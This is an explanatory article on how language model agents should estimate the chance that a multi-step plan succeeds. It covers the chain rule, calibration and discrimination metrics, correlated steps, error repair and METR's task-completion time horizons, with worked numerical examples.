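# Do Language Model Agents Correctly Compound Uncertainty Across Long Plans?

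## What does it mean to estimate the chance that a whole plan succeeds?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce more text, such as explanations or computer code. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions and reading the results. Most of these actions are tool calls, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. A substantial goal takes many actions in a row, and the agent usually reaches it only if nearly all of them go right. Its chance of finishing is therefore lower than its chance of getting any one action right, and to plan well it has to know roughly how much lower. That estimate helps it decide whether to start, do a smaller piece first, or ask a person to check.

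### An agent at work

Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent searches the code for the login routine, opens the file and changes the line that should reject an empty password. It then runs the tests. One fails, so the agent reads the error message, edits the line again and reruns the tests. Each action and its result form a step, and the full record of steps is a trajectory.

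Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide, uses almost the same bug as an example. The guide distinguishes an agent's trajectory, which includes its messages, from the outcome. An agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the login bug, the outcome is whether blank passwords still work and whether anything else broke. An agent's confidence has to be judged against that outcome.

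*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action, each o is the resulting observation, and T is the number of steps. In the paper's experiments, agents could take up to 50 steps.

### The conjunction rule and the chain rule

The chance that several things are all true, or that several steps all succeed, is a joint probability. The conjunction rule puts a ceiling on it. A claim of the form "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

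P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every attempt in which the agent finds the right file and fixes it is also an attempt in which it finds the right file, so it can't do both more often than it finds the file. People still break this rule in some settings, most famously in psychology's "Linda problem".

The chain rule gives the exact value:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A_T) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A_T | A₁, …, A_T₋₁)

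The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of finding the right file. If it finds the file, it has a 90% chance of making the right edit, and if the edit is right, there is a 98% chance that it breaks nothing else. The chance that all three go well is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%. Each number after the first assumes that all earlier steps succeeded. The hazard is the chance that the next step fails under that same assumption. If the hazard has the same value λ at every step, the formula simplifies to (1 − λ)^T, and as Lin and colleagues point out, the chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task.

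Small chances of failure at each step can compound into a large chance that a long plan fails. If an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step and the steps are independent, it completes all twenty steps of a plan 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 82% of the time, though few people watching the agent work would notice the difference of four percentage points per step. The chance that every step so far has succeeded drops below 50% at the 14th step for the 95% agent and at the 69th for the 99% agent. To complete twenty steps 90% of the time, an agent needs about a 99.5% chance of success at each. An agent can therefore be right that each step is almost certain to succeed and still greatly overestimate the chance that the whole plan will.

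The same arithmetic applies when a user needs an agent to succeed every time. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that passes a task on 75% of its attempts has a 0.75³ chance, or about 42%, of passing all three of three attempts.

These products assume independence. Real steps often succeed or fail together, which can push the true figure above or below the simple product.

### Four different abilities

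"Estimating the chance that a plan succeeds" can refer to at least four abilities, and a model can have one and lack another.

Stated probabilities are *coherent* if they follow the rules of probability, whether or not they are accurate. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) describe a system that gives a 70% chance that a claim has support and, when asked the opposite question, a 60% chance that it lacks support. Exactly one of the two is true, so someone who bought a bet that pays $1 on each at those prices would spend $1.30 to collect $1. Coherence can be checked without knowing the correct answers. Li and colleagues tested two systems on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. For Jev, a commercial model that answers with a probability instead of text, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose open model, the average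 difference was 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out.

A system can easily give coherent probabilities that carry no information about the case at hand, though. Li and colleagues' questions each had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. A system that answered "one third" for every label and "two thirds" for every negation would pass all their checks.

*Arithmetic* is the ability to multiply the probabilities when given an explicit problem, such as finding the chance that twenty steps all succeed if each has a 95% chance. A model can have this ability without the others. It might answer 36% to that problem and still say 90% when a developer asks about its own twenty-step job, because the developer didn't tell it to multiply.

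*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events to which a calibrated model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Step confidence is the probability a model states that one step is correct, and whole-task confidence is the probability it states that the entire task will succeed. Plan-level calibration is calibration of whole-task confidence. An agent can multiply its step confidences correctly and still be poorly calibrated at the plan level if those confidences are wrong. If it gives each of twenty independent steps a 99% chance of success and the true chance is 95%, it will estimate an 82% chance of completing the task but succeed only 36% of the time. A model could in principle also achieve plan-level calibration without splitting tasks into steps, by learning how often tasks of a certain kind succeed.

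An agent must also *act sensibly* on the number. Suppose that fixing the login page gains the developer one unit and breaking it loses three. The agent should go ahead only if its chance of success is above 75%, and at 36% it should ask for help. Researchers disagree about whether models behave this way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their uncertainty accurately and then act as if errors hardly matter, even under severe penalties. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a change of conditions moved the rate at which models committed to an action by 48 percentage points, while the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% changed only from 4.7 points to 7.7.

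More recently, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models hundreds of cases from medicine, a social deduction game and social science, with 16 prompts per case. Some prompts expressed the same decision rule in different ways, such as "Act if the probability is above 33%", "a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm" and a bet that pays two to one. Weaker models used different thresholds depending on the wording, and often higher ones when the prompt described a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots, switched from "no" to "yes" close to the probability the instructions implied. So the gap between the probabilities models state and the decisions they make probably narrows as models improve, at least for one-off decisions, but the study did not test long tasks.

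*Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a game with hidden information, points out that a model's stated probabilities can be badly calibrated even if it acts on them consistently, or well calibrated even if it doesn't. Each experiment below tests only some of the four abilities. A model that gets a word problem about conjunctions wrong may still be good at forecasting whether its own coding jobs will succeed, and the reverse can happen too.

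### Getting a probability out of a model

Researchers have three main ways to obtain a model's confidence.

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question and its own answer, then asks it to score its confidence that the answer is correct from 0 to 100. With an agent, the experimenter can ask before the job starts, partway through, or once the agent treats the job as finished. These are different questions because the agent has more information by the end.

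Another way is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often the answers agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, took 16 samples per question. If 12 of the 16 gave the same answer, that answer would get a confidence of 75%. The method assumes, as they state, that the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty. For agents, it also takes a lot of computation, since every sample may be an entire run, and it is less clear what counts as agreement. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call to an outside service may return different results on different days.

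The remaining way is to read token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The experimenter can show the model its own answer, ask "true or false?", and record the probability of "true". Alternatively, the experimenter can average the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Both methods require token probabilities, which the makers of many commercial models do not provide.

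These methods can give different confidence values for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer when they read its token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated. Li and colleagues found a similar effect on coherence. Qwen's error on negations was 0.122 when it wrote a number and 0.293 when they read the probability of its first token instead. A result from one method may therefore not carry over to another.

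### Scoring the numbers

Here are five invented predictions from a coding agent. The agent states its chance of success before each task, and the developer later records whether it succeeded.

| Task | Stated chance | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the login bug | 90% | success | 0.01 |
| Add a search box | 80% | failure | 0.64 |
| Upgrade a library | 70% | failure | 0.49 |
| Speed up a page | 40% | success | 0.36 |
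| Move the database | 20% | failure | 0.04 |

The *signed gap* is mean stated confidence minus the observed success rate. The agent's stated confidence averages 60% and it succeeded on 40% of the tasks, so the gap is +0.20. A positive gap means the agent is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average absolute gap between stated confidence and observed success across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If we split the table at 50%, the upper three predictions average 80% and one of them came true, a gap of 47 points. The lower two average 30% and one of them came true, a gap of 20 points. The ECE is therefore 0.36. It is larger than the signed gap, in which the agent's overconfidence in the upper group and underconfidence in the lower group partly cancel. ECE also depends on the grouping,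 and would be 0.48 if each prediction had its own group. Real studies use far more predictions, commonly in ten groups.

The *Brier score*, which can be computed without groups, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Here it is 0.31, and lower is better. Better calibration lowers the score, and so does better separation of easy tasks from hard ones.

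That separation is called *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The table contains six pairs of one success and one failure. The login bug received higher confidence than all three failures, and the page speed-up received higher confidence than one, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

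A rule that estimates 40% for every task would beat the agent on three of the four measures. Its signed gap and ECE are both zero, and its Brier score is better, at 0.24. But its AUROC is 0.5, so it gives the developer no idea which task to worry about. The agent's estimates, though inflated, would have led the developer to check the database move first. Matta and colleagues argue more generally that a predictor that always gives the model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero but provides no information about any single question.

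They add that calibration depends on both the model and the mix of questions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of short jobs and 30% of long ones, and estimates a 60% chance of success for every job, is calibrated on an even mix of the two. If it gets only long jobs, its estimate is twice its actual success rate.

A near-zero signed gap between the average forecast and the actual rate can hide forecasts that are worse than uninformed guesses. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, the average forecast was 49.1% and the events happened 50.6% of the time. But when models forecast a 55–65% chance, the event happened in 35.3% of cases, and when they forecast 35–45%, it happened in 66.7%, so a user would have done better in these ranges by betting against them.

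An agent can get a perfect coherence score by giving 100% confidence to every step and to the whole plan, even if the plan is likely to fail. Matta and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the chain rule on questions that require two facts in turn. They compared a Qwen model's confidence in the full answer with the product of its confidences in the two parts. The average mismatch was 0.06 for stated confidence and 0.257 for confidence estimated by repeated sampling. Stated confidence had the smaller mismatch because it was close to 100% for almost every answer, which kept the product close to 100% too. On a separate set of factual questions, stated confidence was worse than sampling at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC below 0.6 against 0.825.

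## When is it right to multiply the chances of the steps?

The chain rule is exact because it multiplies each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates usually gives a wrong answer, because those rates also count attempts in which an earlier step had failed.

Suppose a developer runs the login-bug agent 100 times. It finds the right file in 80 runs and makes the right edit in 72 of those. It can't make the right edit in the wrong file, so its overall success rate at editing is 72%. The chain rule multiplies the 80% rate of finding the file by the 90% rate of making the right edit once the file is found (72 of 80), which gives the correct 72%. Multiplying the overall rates, 80% and 72%, gives about 58%, which is too low because it counts the 20 runs with the wrong file twice, once as failures to find the file and again as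 failures to edit it.

Write p for a step's overall success rate and q for its success rate given that all earlier steps succeeded. The hazard λ is then 1 − q, and the chain rule for R, the chance that all T steps succeed, becomes

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T)

Lin and colleagues note that this holds however the steps depend on each other. The naive product, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, equals R when p and q are the same at every step, as they always are if the steps are independent. Otherwise, it equals R only if the differences between p and q happen to cancel. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the independence formula "only a baseline" in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

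Hazards are harder to measure than overall rates, because only attempts that reach a step without a failure can be used to estimate that step's hazard. If the hazard is 10% at every step, about 135 of 1,000 attempts reach the 20th step without a failure.

### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show how inaccurate it can be to simply multiply the steps' chances. In their example, two steps each succeed half the time.

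- If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the agent completes both 50% of the time.
- If each step has its own coin, it completes both 25% of the time.
- If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails of the same coin, it never completes both.

An agent that states 50% before each step is perfectly calibrated at each step in all three cases. Multiplying its confidences gives 25% every time, which is right only with separate coins. The product of calibrated step confidences can therefore be too high or too low, which is Lin and colleagues' Proposition 1.

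It is right to multiply the chances of two steps only when the correlation ρ between their outcomes is zero. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two 50% steps, the chance that both succeed is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives the three answers above for ρ = 1, 0 and −1. With two 90% steps it is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, so dependence changes the result less.

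Someone who knows the success rates but not the correlation can still put limits on the answer. These are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both succeed) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

By the conjunction rule, a plan's chance of success is at most the success rate of its least reliable step. The chance is lowest when failures overlap as little as possible. For example, two steps that each fail 10% of the time can ruin at most 20% of attempts. In general, the lower limit is 100% minus the sum of all the failure rates, or zero if that is negative. For a plan of twenty equally reliable steps, the limits are as follows.

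| Success rate of each step | Lowest possible | Naive product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.5% |

If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the steps' failures are related. At 99% per step, the range narrows to between 80% and 99%. Multiplying the steps' chances gives 82%, so dependence between steps can raise the true figure by 17 points but lower it by only two.

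With three or more steps, multiplying the chances can give the wrong answer even when every pair of steps is independent. Suppose two steps each depend on a separate fair coin flip, and a third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome. Each step succeeds half of the time and every pair is independent, so multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three. The actual chance is 25%, because the third step always succeeds when the first two do. If the third step instead succeeds exactly when the first two differ, the agent never completes all three.

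### Dependence along a longer plan

Lin and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the exact difference between the true chance and the naive product for a plan of any length:

R − p₁p₂…p_T = the sum, over every step k from 2 to T, of (q₁…q_{k−1}) × (q_k − p_k) × (p_{k+1}…p_T)

The derivation starts with the naive product and replaces each overall rate p_k with the conditional rate q_k, from the first step to the last. Each replacement changes the product by q_k − p_k times the other factors, which are conditional rates for earlier steps and overall rates for later ones. Step 1 has no earlier steps, so its two rates are equal and replacing one with the other doesn't change the product.

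The gap at each step has its own formula:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

Here ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and success at all the steps before it. If it is positive at every step, the true chance is higher than the naive product. The middle factor measures how uncertain step k is, and is largest for a step with a 50% chance of success. The last factor depends on R_{k−1}, the chance that all earlier steps succeeded. It is 0.33 when that chance is 90%, 1 when it is 50% and 3 when it is 10%, so the same correlation produces a larger gap late in a plan.

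Mixed task difficulty is a common source of positive correlation between steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half of its tasks and 80% of the time on the other half, and that steps within any one task are independent. The agent completes all ten steps on 90% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones, or about 51% overall. Its average success rate per step is 89.5%, and raising that to the tenth power gives only 33%.

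The correlation between any two steps in this example is only about 0.1, and it arises because a success is evidence that the task is easy. After nine successes in a row, the task has an 87% chance of being easy, and the chance that the next step succeeds has risen from 89.5% to 96.6%. With twenty steps, the agent succeeds 41% of the time, nearly four times the naive product of 11%. If the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones, though, it should estimate a 90% chance of success for an easy ten-step task and 11% for a hard one, rather than 51% for both.

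Using one average success rate for all the steps in a task hides the hard step and makes the estimated chance of completing the task too high. This is the opposite of the error from averaging easy and hard tasks together, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a task has nineteen steps with a 99.9% chance of success each and one with a 40% chance, all independent. The true chance of completing it is 39%. The average step has a 96.9% chance, and raising that to the twentieth power gives 53%.

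Mistakes that cause further mistakes also create positive correlation between steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time until its first error, and 50% of the time afterwards because its notes now contain something false. Its chance of getting all twenty steps right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The 50% rate doesn't affect this figure, because it applies only to attempts that already contain an error. But it does lower the overall success rates of later steps, to about 90% by the 20th, so multiplying the overall success rates of all twenty steps gives only 33%.

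Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue the reverse, that positively correlated failures push success *below* the product. If each step fails with probability ε and the covariance between failures is ρε², they derive this limit:

P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

The shared coin is a counterexample. With two steps, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the limit is 29%, but the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Khanal and colleagues are right that positive correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more between attempts. But if the average number of failures stays the same, concentrating them in fewer attempts leaves more attempts with none. Their agents' success rates mostly fell faster with task length than independence would predict, but that could happen without correlation if later steps were harder than earlier ones.

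Negative correlation between steps makes the true chance of completing a plan lower than the product of the steps' chances. For example, an agent with a fixed time budget might succeed at an early step by working slowly, then have too little time for a later one. Whether positive or negative correlation has the larger effect in practice is an empirical question. In the household text game runs that Lin and colleagues measured, the true chance was higher than the product.

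Proposition 2 also implies that the error is at most the sum of the absolute gaps between q and p. This limit is most useful for short plans. For twenty steps with 90% success rates, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push the limit above 100 percentage points, where it no longer constrains the error.

### How small errors in the steps grow

The discussion so far has assumed that the step rates are correct. If an agent estimates that each of twenty independent steps has a 95% chance of success, but the true chance is 90%, it will predict a 36% chance of finishing the plan when the true chance is 12%.

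The ratio of the agent's estimated chance of success to its true chance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each step multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the agent overestimates its chance by a factor of 1.7 after ten steps, 2.9 after twenty and 15 after fifty. The difference in percentage points peaks at about 26 after 13 steps and then shrinks, because both chances approach zero. At fifty steps the agent's estimate is 7.7% and the true chance is 0.5%, which would look like a small calibration error on a chart. A study that reports only the signed difference can therefore make an agent seem better calibrated on very long tasks than on medium ones.

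Even a reliable agent can substantially overestimate its chance of completing a long plan. If it believes it has a 99% chance of success at each step and the true figure is 98%, it expects to complete twenty steps 82% of the time but does so only 67% of the time. Few tests of single steps include enough trials to distinguish 98% from 99% with confidence.

The same error distorts an agent's idea of how long a task it can handle. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the number of independent steps n that an agent can complete with probability s when each step fails with probability ε:

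n = log(s) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(s) / ε

Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of plan an agent can complete at a given success rate. An agent that fails at 10% of steps but estimates that it fails at 5% will overestimate that length by about a factor of two.

Errors in step confidence can distort the product even when they average out to zero. Suppose every step has a 95% chance of success, but the agent's stated confidence is 100% for every step in half of its tasks and 90% in the other half. Its step confidence averages the correct 95%, but its twenty-step products are 100% and 12%, which average 56%, while the true success rate is 36%. Lin and colleagues show that this bias depends on how strongly the step confidences are correlated within a task.

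Overconfidence about individual steps and positive dependence between them can also cancel out. Consider the agent that gives each step a 95% chance of success when the true chance is 90%. If its steps tend to succeed together, it might finish all twenty 30% of the time, instead of the 12% expected if they were independent. Multiplying its step confidences gives 36%, which is only six points too high, even though each step confidence is as wrong as before. A good whole-task estimate therefore doesn't prove that the agent's step estimates are good or that it has understood how the steps depend on each other.

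### What repair does

All of these calculations treat a failed step as the end of the attempt. Real agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. If a step fails with probability ε and the agent immediately repairs a share r of its failures, the chance of completing T independent steps becomes

(1 − ε(1 − r))^T

In a long plan, repairing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of steps but catches and fixes 80% of those failures. That leaves unfixed failures at 2% of steps, and the agent completes a twenty-step plan 67% of the time, compared with 12% without repair. If it fixes half of its failures, it finishes 36% of the time, and if it fixes 95%, it finishes 90% of the time.

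Mistakes may also go unnoticed for a while before they do harm. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. In their illustration, a clean agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and a contaminated agent has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. An agent that can never recover has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated agent has a 25% chance per step of returning to the clean state, that rises to about 60%. In both cases, the chance of making no errors in 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%. These parameters are invented, but they show why an agent's rate of first errors is a poor predictor of its success when it has time to recover.

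*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) takes a similar approach to recorded runs. It sorts an agent's steps into states, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and estimates how often the agent moves from each state to another, to success or to fatal failure. A retry is a move back to an earlier state. The resulting model gives the chance that the agent succeeds within a given number of steps. This chance can only rise as the limit increases, because the agent has more opportunities to finish, whereas the naive product falls with every added step.

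The naive product should include only the steps that must succeed. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can lengthen a task from twenty operations to eighty. Someone who counted all eighty as necessary steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would estimate a 2% chance of completing a task that the agent might finish quite often.

Repair has limits. One repair method is to have a model answer each step several times and take the most common answer. If the model errs 10% of the time and its errors are independent, a vote of three cuts the error rate to at most 2.8%. But if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time, and adding votes raises the error rate further. *LEAD* (2026) found both situations in puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's older o4-mini model had an error rate of at most 8% at every step in puzzles of up to 12 discs,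 and voting worked well. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few steps in the larger puzzles wrong more than half of the time, and voting could not get them past those steps. An average repair rate would hide these steps, just as an average step success rate does.

### What counts as a successful step?

Suppose the agent edits the wrong line, a test fails, and it then edits the right line. The first edit did not do what it was meant to do, but it did not stop the agent from fixing the bug.

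Lin and colleagues compare two ways to label steps. Under *local-goal* labels, a step succeeds if it did what it was meant to do. Under *survival* labels, a step succeeds if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. The wrong edit fails under local-goal labels but succeeds under survival labels.

Survival labels make the arithmetic work by definition, because the task succeeds exactly when every step does. They also change the result in the coin example. When one step needs heads and the other tails, the task is impossible from the start, so neither step ever succeeds under these labels, and an agent that gives each step a 50% chance is overconfident. But nobody can assign a survival label by looking at the step alone. Someone has to work out whether the task is still possible, which is most of the problem the step labels were supposed to solve.

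Local-goal labels are easier to observe but often ambiguous. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues that long tasks have many valid solution paths, so several different actions may be correct at any point and "local correctness" has no clear meaning. Hathidara proposes that the agent instead state, at each step, the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. Those numbers should not be multiplied. If an agent says 60% at each of twenty steps, its estimate for the task is 60%. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems often produce a confidence signal about one thing, such as a single step, and use it to decide about another, such as the whole run. The arithmetic is right only if the number is taken to refer to the same thing when it is used as when it was produced.

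Even people who study a failed run afterward can disagree about which step failed. Wang and colleagues had a language model find the earliest step at which each run went wrong in a way that led to its failure. They compared this with human labels of the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, the model chose an earlier step than the one humans had labeled. Both definitions can be reasonable and still give different hazards for the same runs.

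A benchmark's grading rules can also change what counts as success. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of workflow segments when each was run alone and 72.7% of twenty-segment chains. If the segments were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the chains. The benchmark grades a chain only on its final segment and the earlier checks that later work depends on, so some of the gap may come from easier grading rather than from dependence between segments or repair of earlier errors.

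The size of a step is also a choice. The login fix could count as four large steps or twenty tool calls, and its chance of success is the same either way. An agent that gives every step a 95% chance of success, whatever its size, would estimate 81% for the four-step version and 36% for the twenty-step one, so at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

### When is a whole-task estimate wrong?

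Suppose an agent gives each of twenty steps a 95% chance of success and the whole task a 60% chance. Multiplying the chances of the steps gives about 36%, but the 60% estimate isn't necessarily wrong. The difference could easily arise if success on one step makes success on the others more likely, or if the agent can fix failed steps.

The estimate would be incoherent if the agent had meant that each step has a 95% chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, and if it could not recover from a failure. The chain rule would then put the chance of completing the whole task at 36%. If the agent meant each step's overall success rate, and the task still needs every step to succeed, any whole-task estimate from 0% to 95% is coherent. If the agent can repair failures, an estimate above 95% can also be coherent. For example, an agent whose edits each have a 50% chance of working, and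 which can test its work and make five independent tries, will end up with a working edit 97% of the time.

The 60% estimate is *calibrated* if the agent completes about 60% of the tasks to which it gives that estimate, whatever the product of its step confidences is.

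## How fast does agents' success fall as tasks get longer?

An agent needs to know roughly how success falls with task length to estimate its chances well. Researchers measure length either by how long a person would need for the task or by how many steps the agent takes, and the decline looks quite different depending on which measure they use.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 can keep working. Agents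 are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe where these numbers come from. METR wrote 228 software tasks and timed engineers on them, typically with about four attempts per task, then averaged the times of the attempts that succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's value instead. It ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve:

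log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5.

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In February 2026, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in early March.

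The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the best models were close to solving every task in the set. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent therefore needs to know more about a task than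 how long it would take a human.

### If the hazard were constant

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the decline. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon H as its half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / H)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon at any other success rate s follows from the same formula:

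horizon at s = H × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

For s = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For s = 0.99 the multiplier is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. The agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would therefore complete 39-minute tasks 80% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

If the hazard were constant, one measurement would determine the whole curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who wants a 99% figure has to extrapolate, and the obvious way is to assume a constant hazard.

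The published horizons don't fit the model well, though. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's figures for GPT-5 and its predecessor o3. The table also includes an older model and a newer one.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | 15% |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 7% |
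| *Constant hazard* | | | *32%* |

All four shares are well below a third. Success starts to fall on shorter tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and then falls more slowly. If a curve of METR's form passes through both of GPT-5's horizons, GPT-5 completes about 24% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, where a constant hazard gives 6%. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is about 30 seconds, where a constant hazard gives two minutes. An agent that assumed a constant hazard would therefore underestimate its chances on very long tasks and overestimate them on short ones.

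Some of this gap could come from measurement error. If METR misjudged how long many tasks take humans, some hard tasks are counted as short and some easy tasks as long, which flattens the curve. METR (2026) expects this noise to push 80% horizons down and 50% horizons up for the most capable models. One estimate is that correcting for the noise would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by around 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of up to 60%. Even with a 60% cut, Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon of 63 minutes would be only 18% of its 50% horizon. The correction would also lengthen the 80% horizon by an unknown amount, so noise could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

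METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In their re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models, and predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately. They found that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, a model that completes half of 30-minute tasks should complete 95% of 2-minute ones. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, the same model would complete only slightly more of the 2-minute tasks than of the 30-minute ones.

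However, both comparisons are across different tasks, so they don't show how the hazard changes within a run. As in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, such a mix slows the decline in success even if the hazard is constant within each task. METR's own results suggest that the mix matters a lot.

Errors in the human completion times also make the absolute horizons uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times it tested. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the hazard is constant, an agent's true chance of success on a task at its stated 50% horizon could then be anywhere from 20% to 74%.

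### Trying the same task again

On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR finds that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can therefore reflect both differences between tasks and chance variation between attempts at the same task.

METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance at every task, it would succeed on all six runs for only one task in 64, not one in three. Suppose for simplicity that the tasks with mixed results each have a 50% chance. Then the two ways of reading "50%" have very different consequences for anyone who repeats a task:

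| | Same 50% chance at every task | The split METR found |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| All six runs succeed | 2% | 34% |
| At least one of six succeeds | 98% | 66% |

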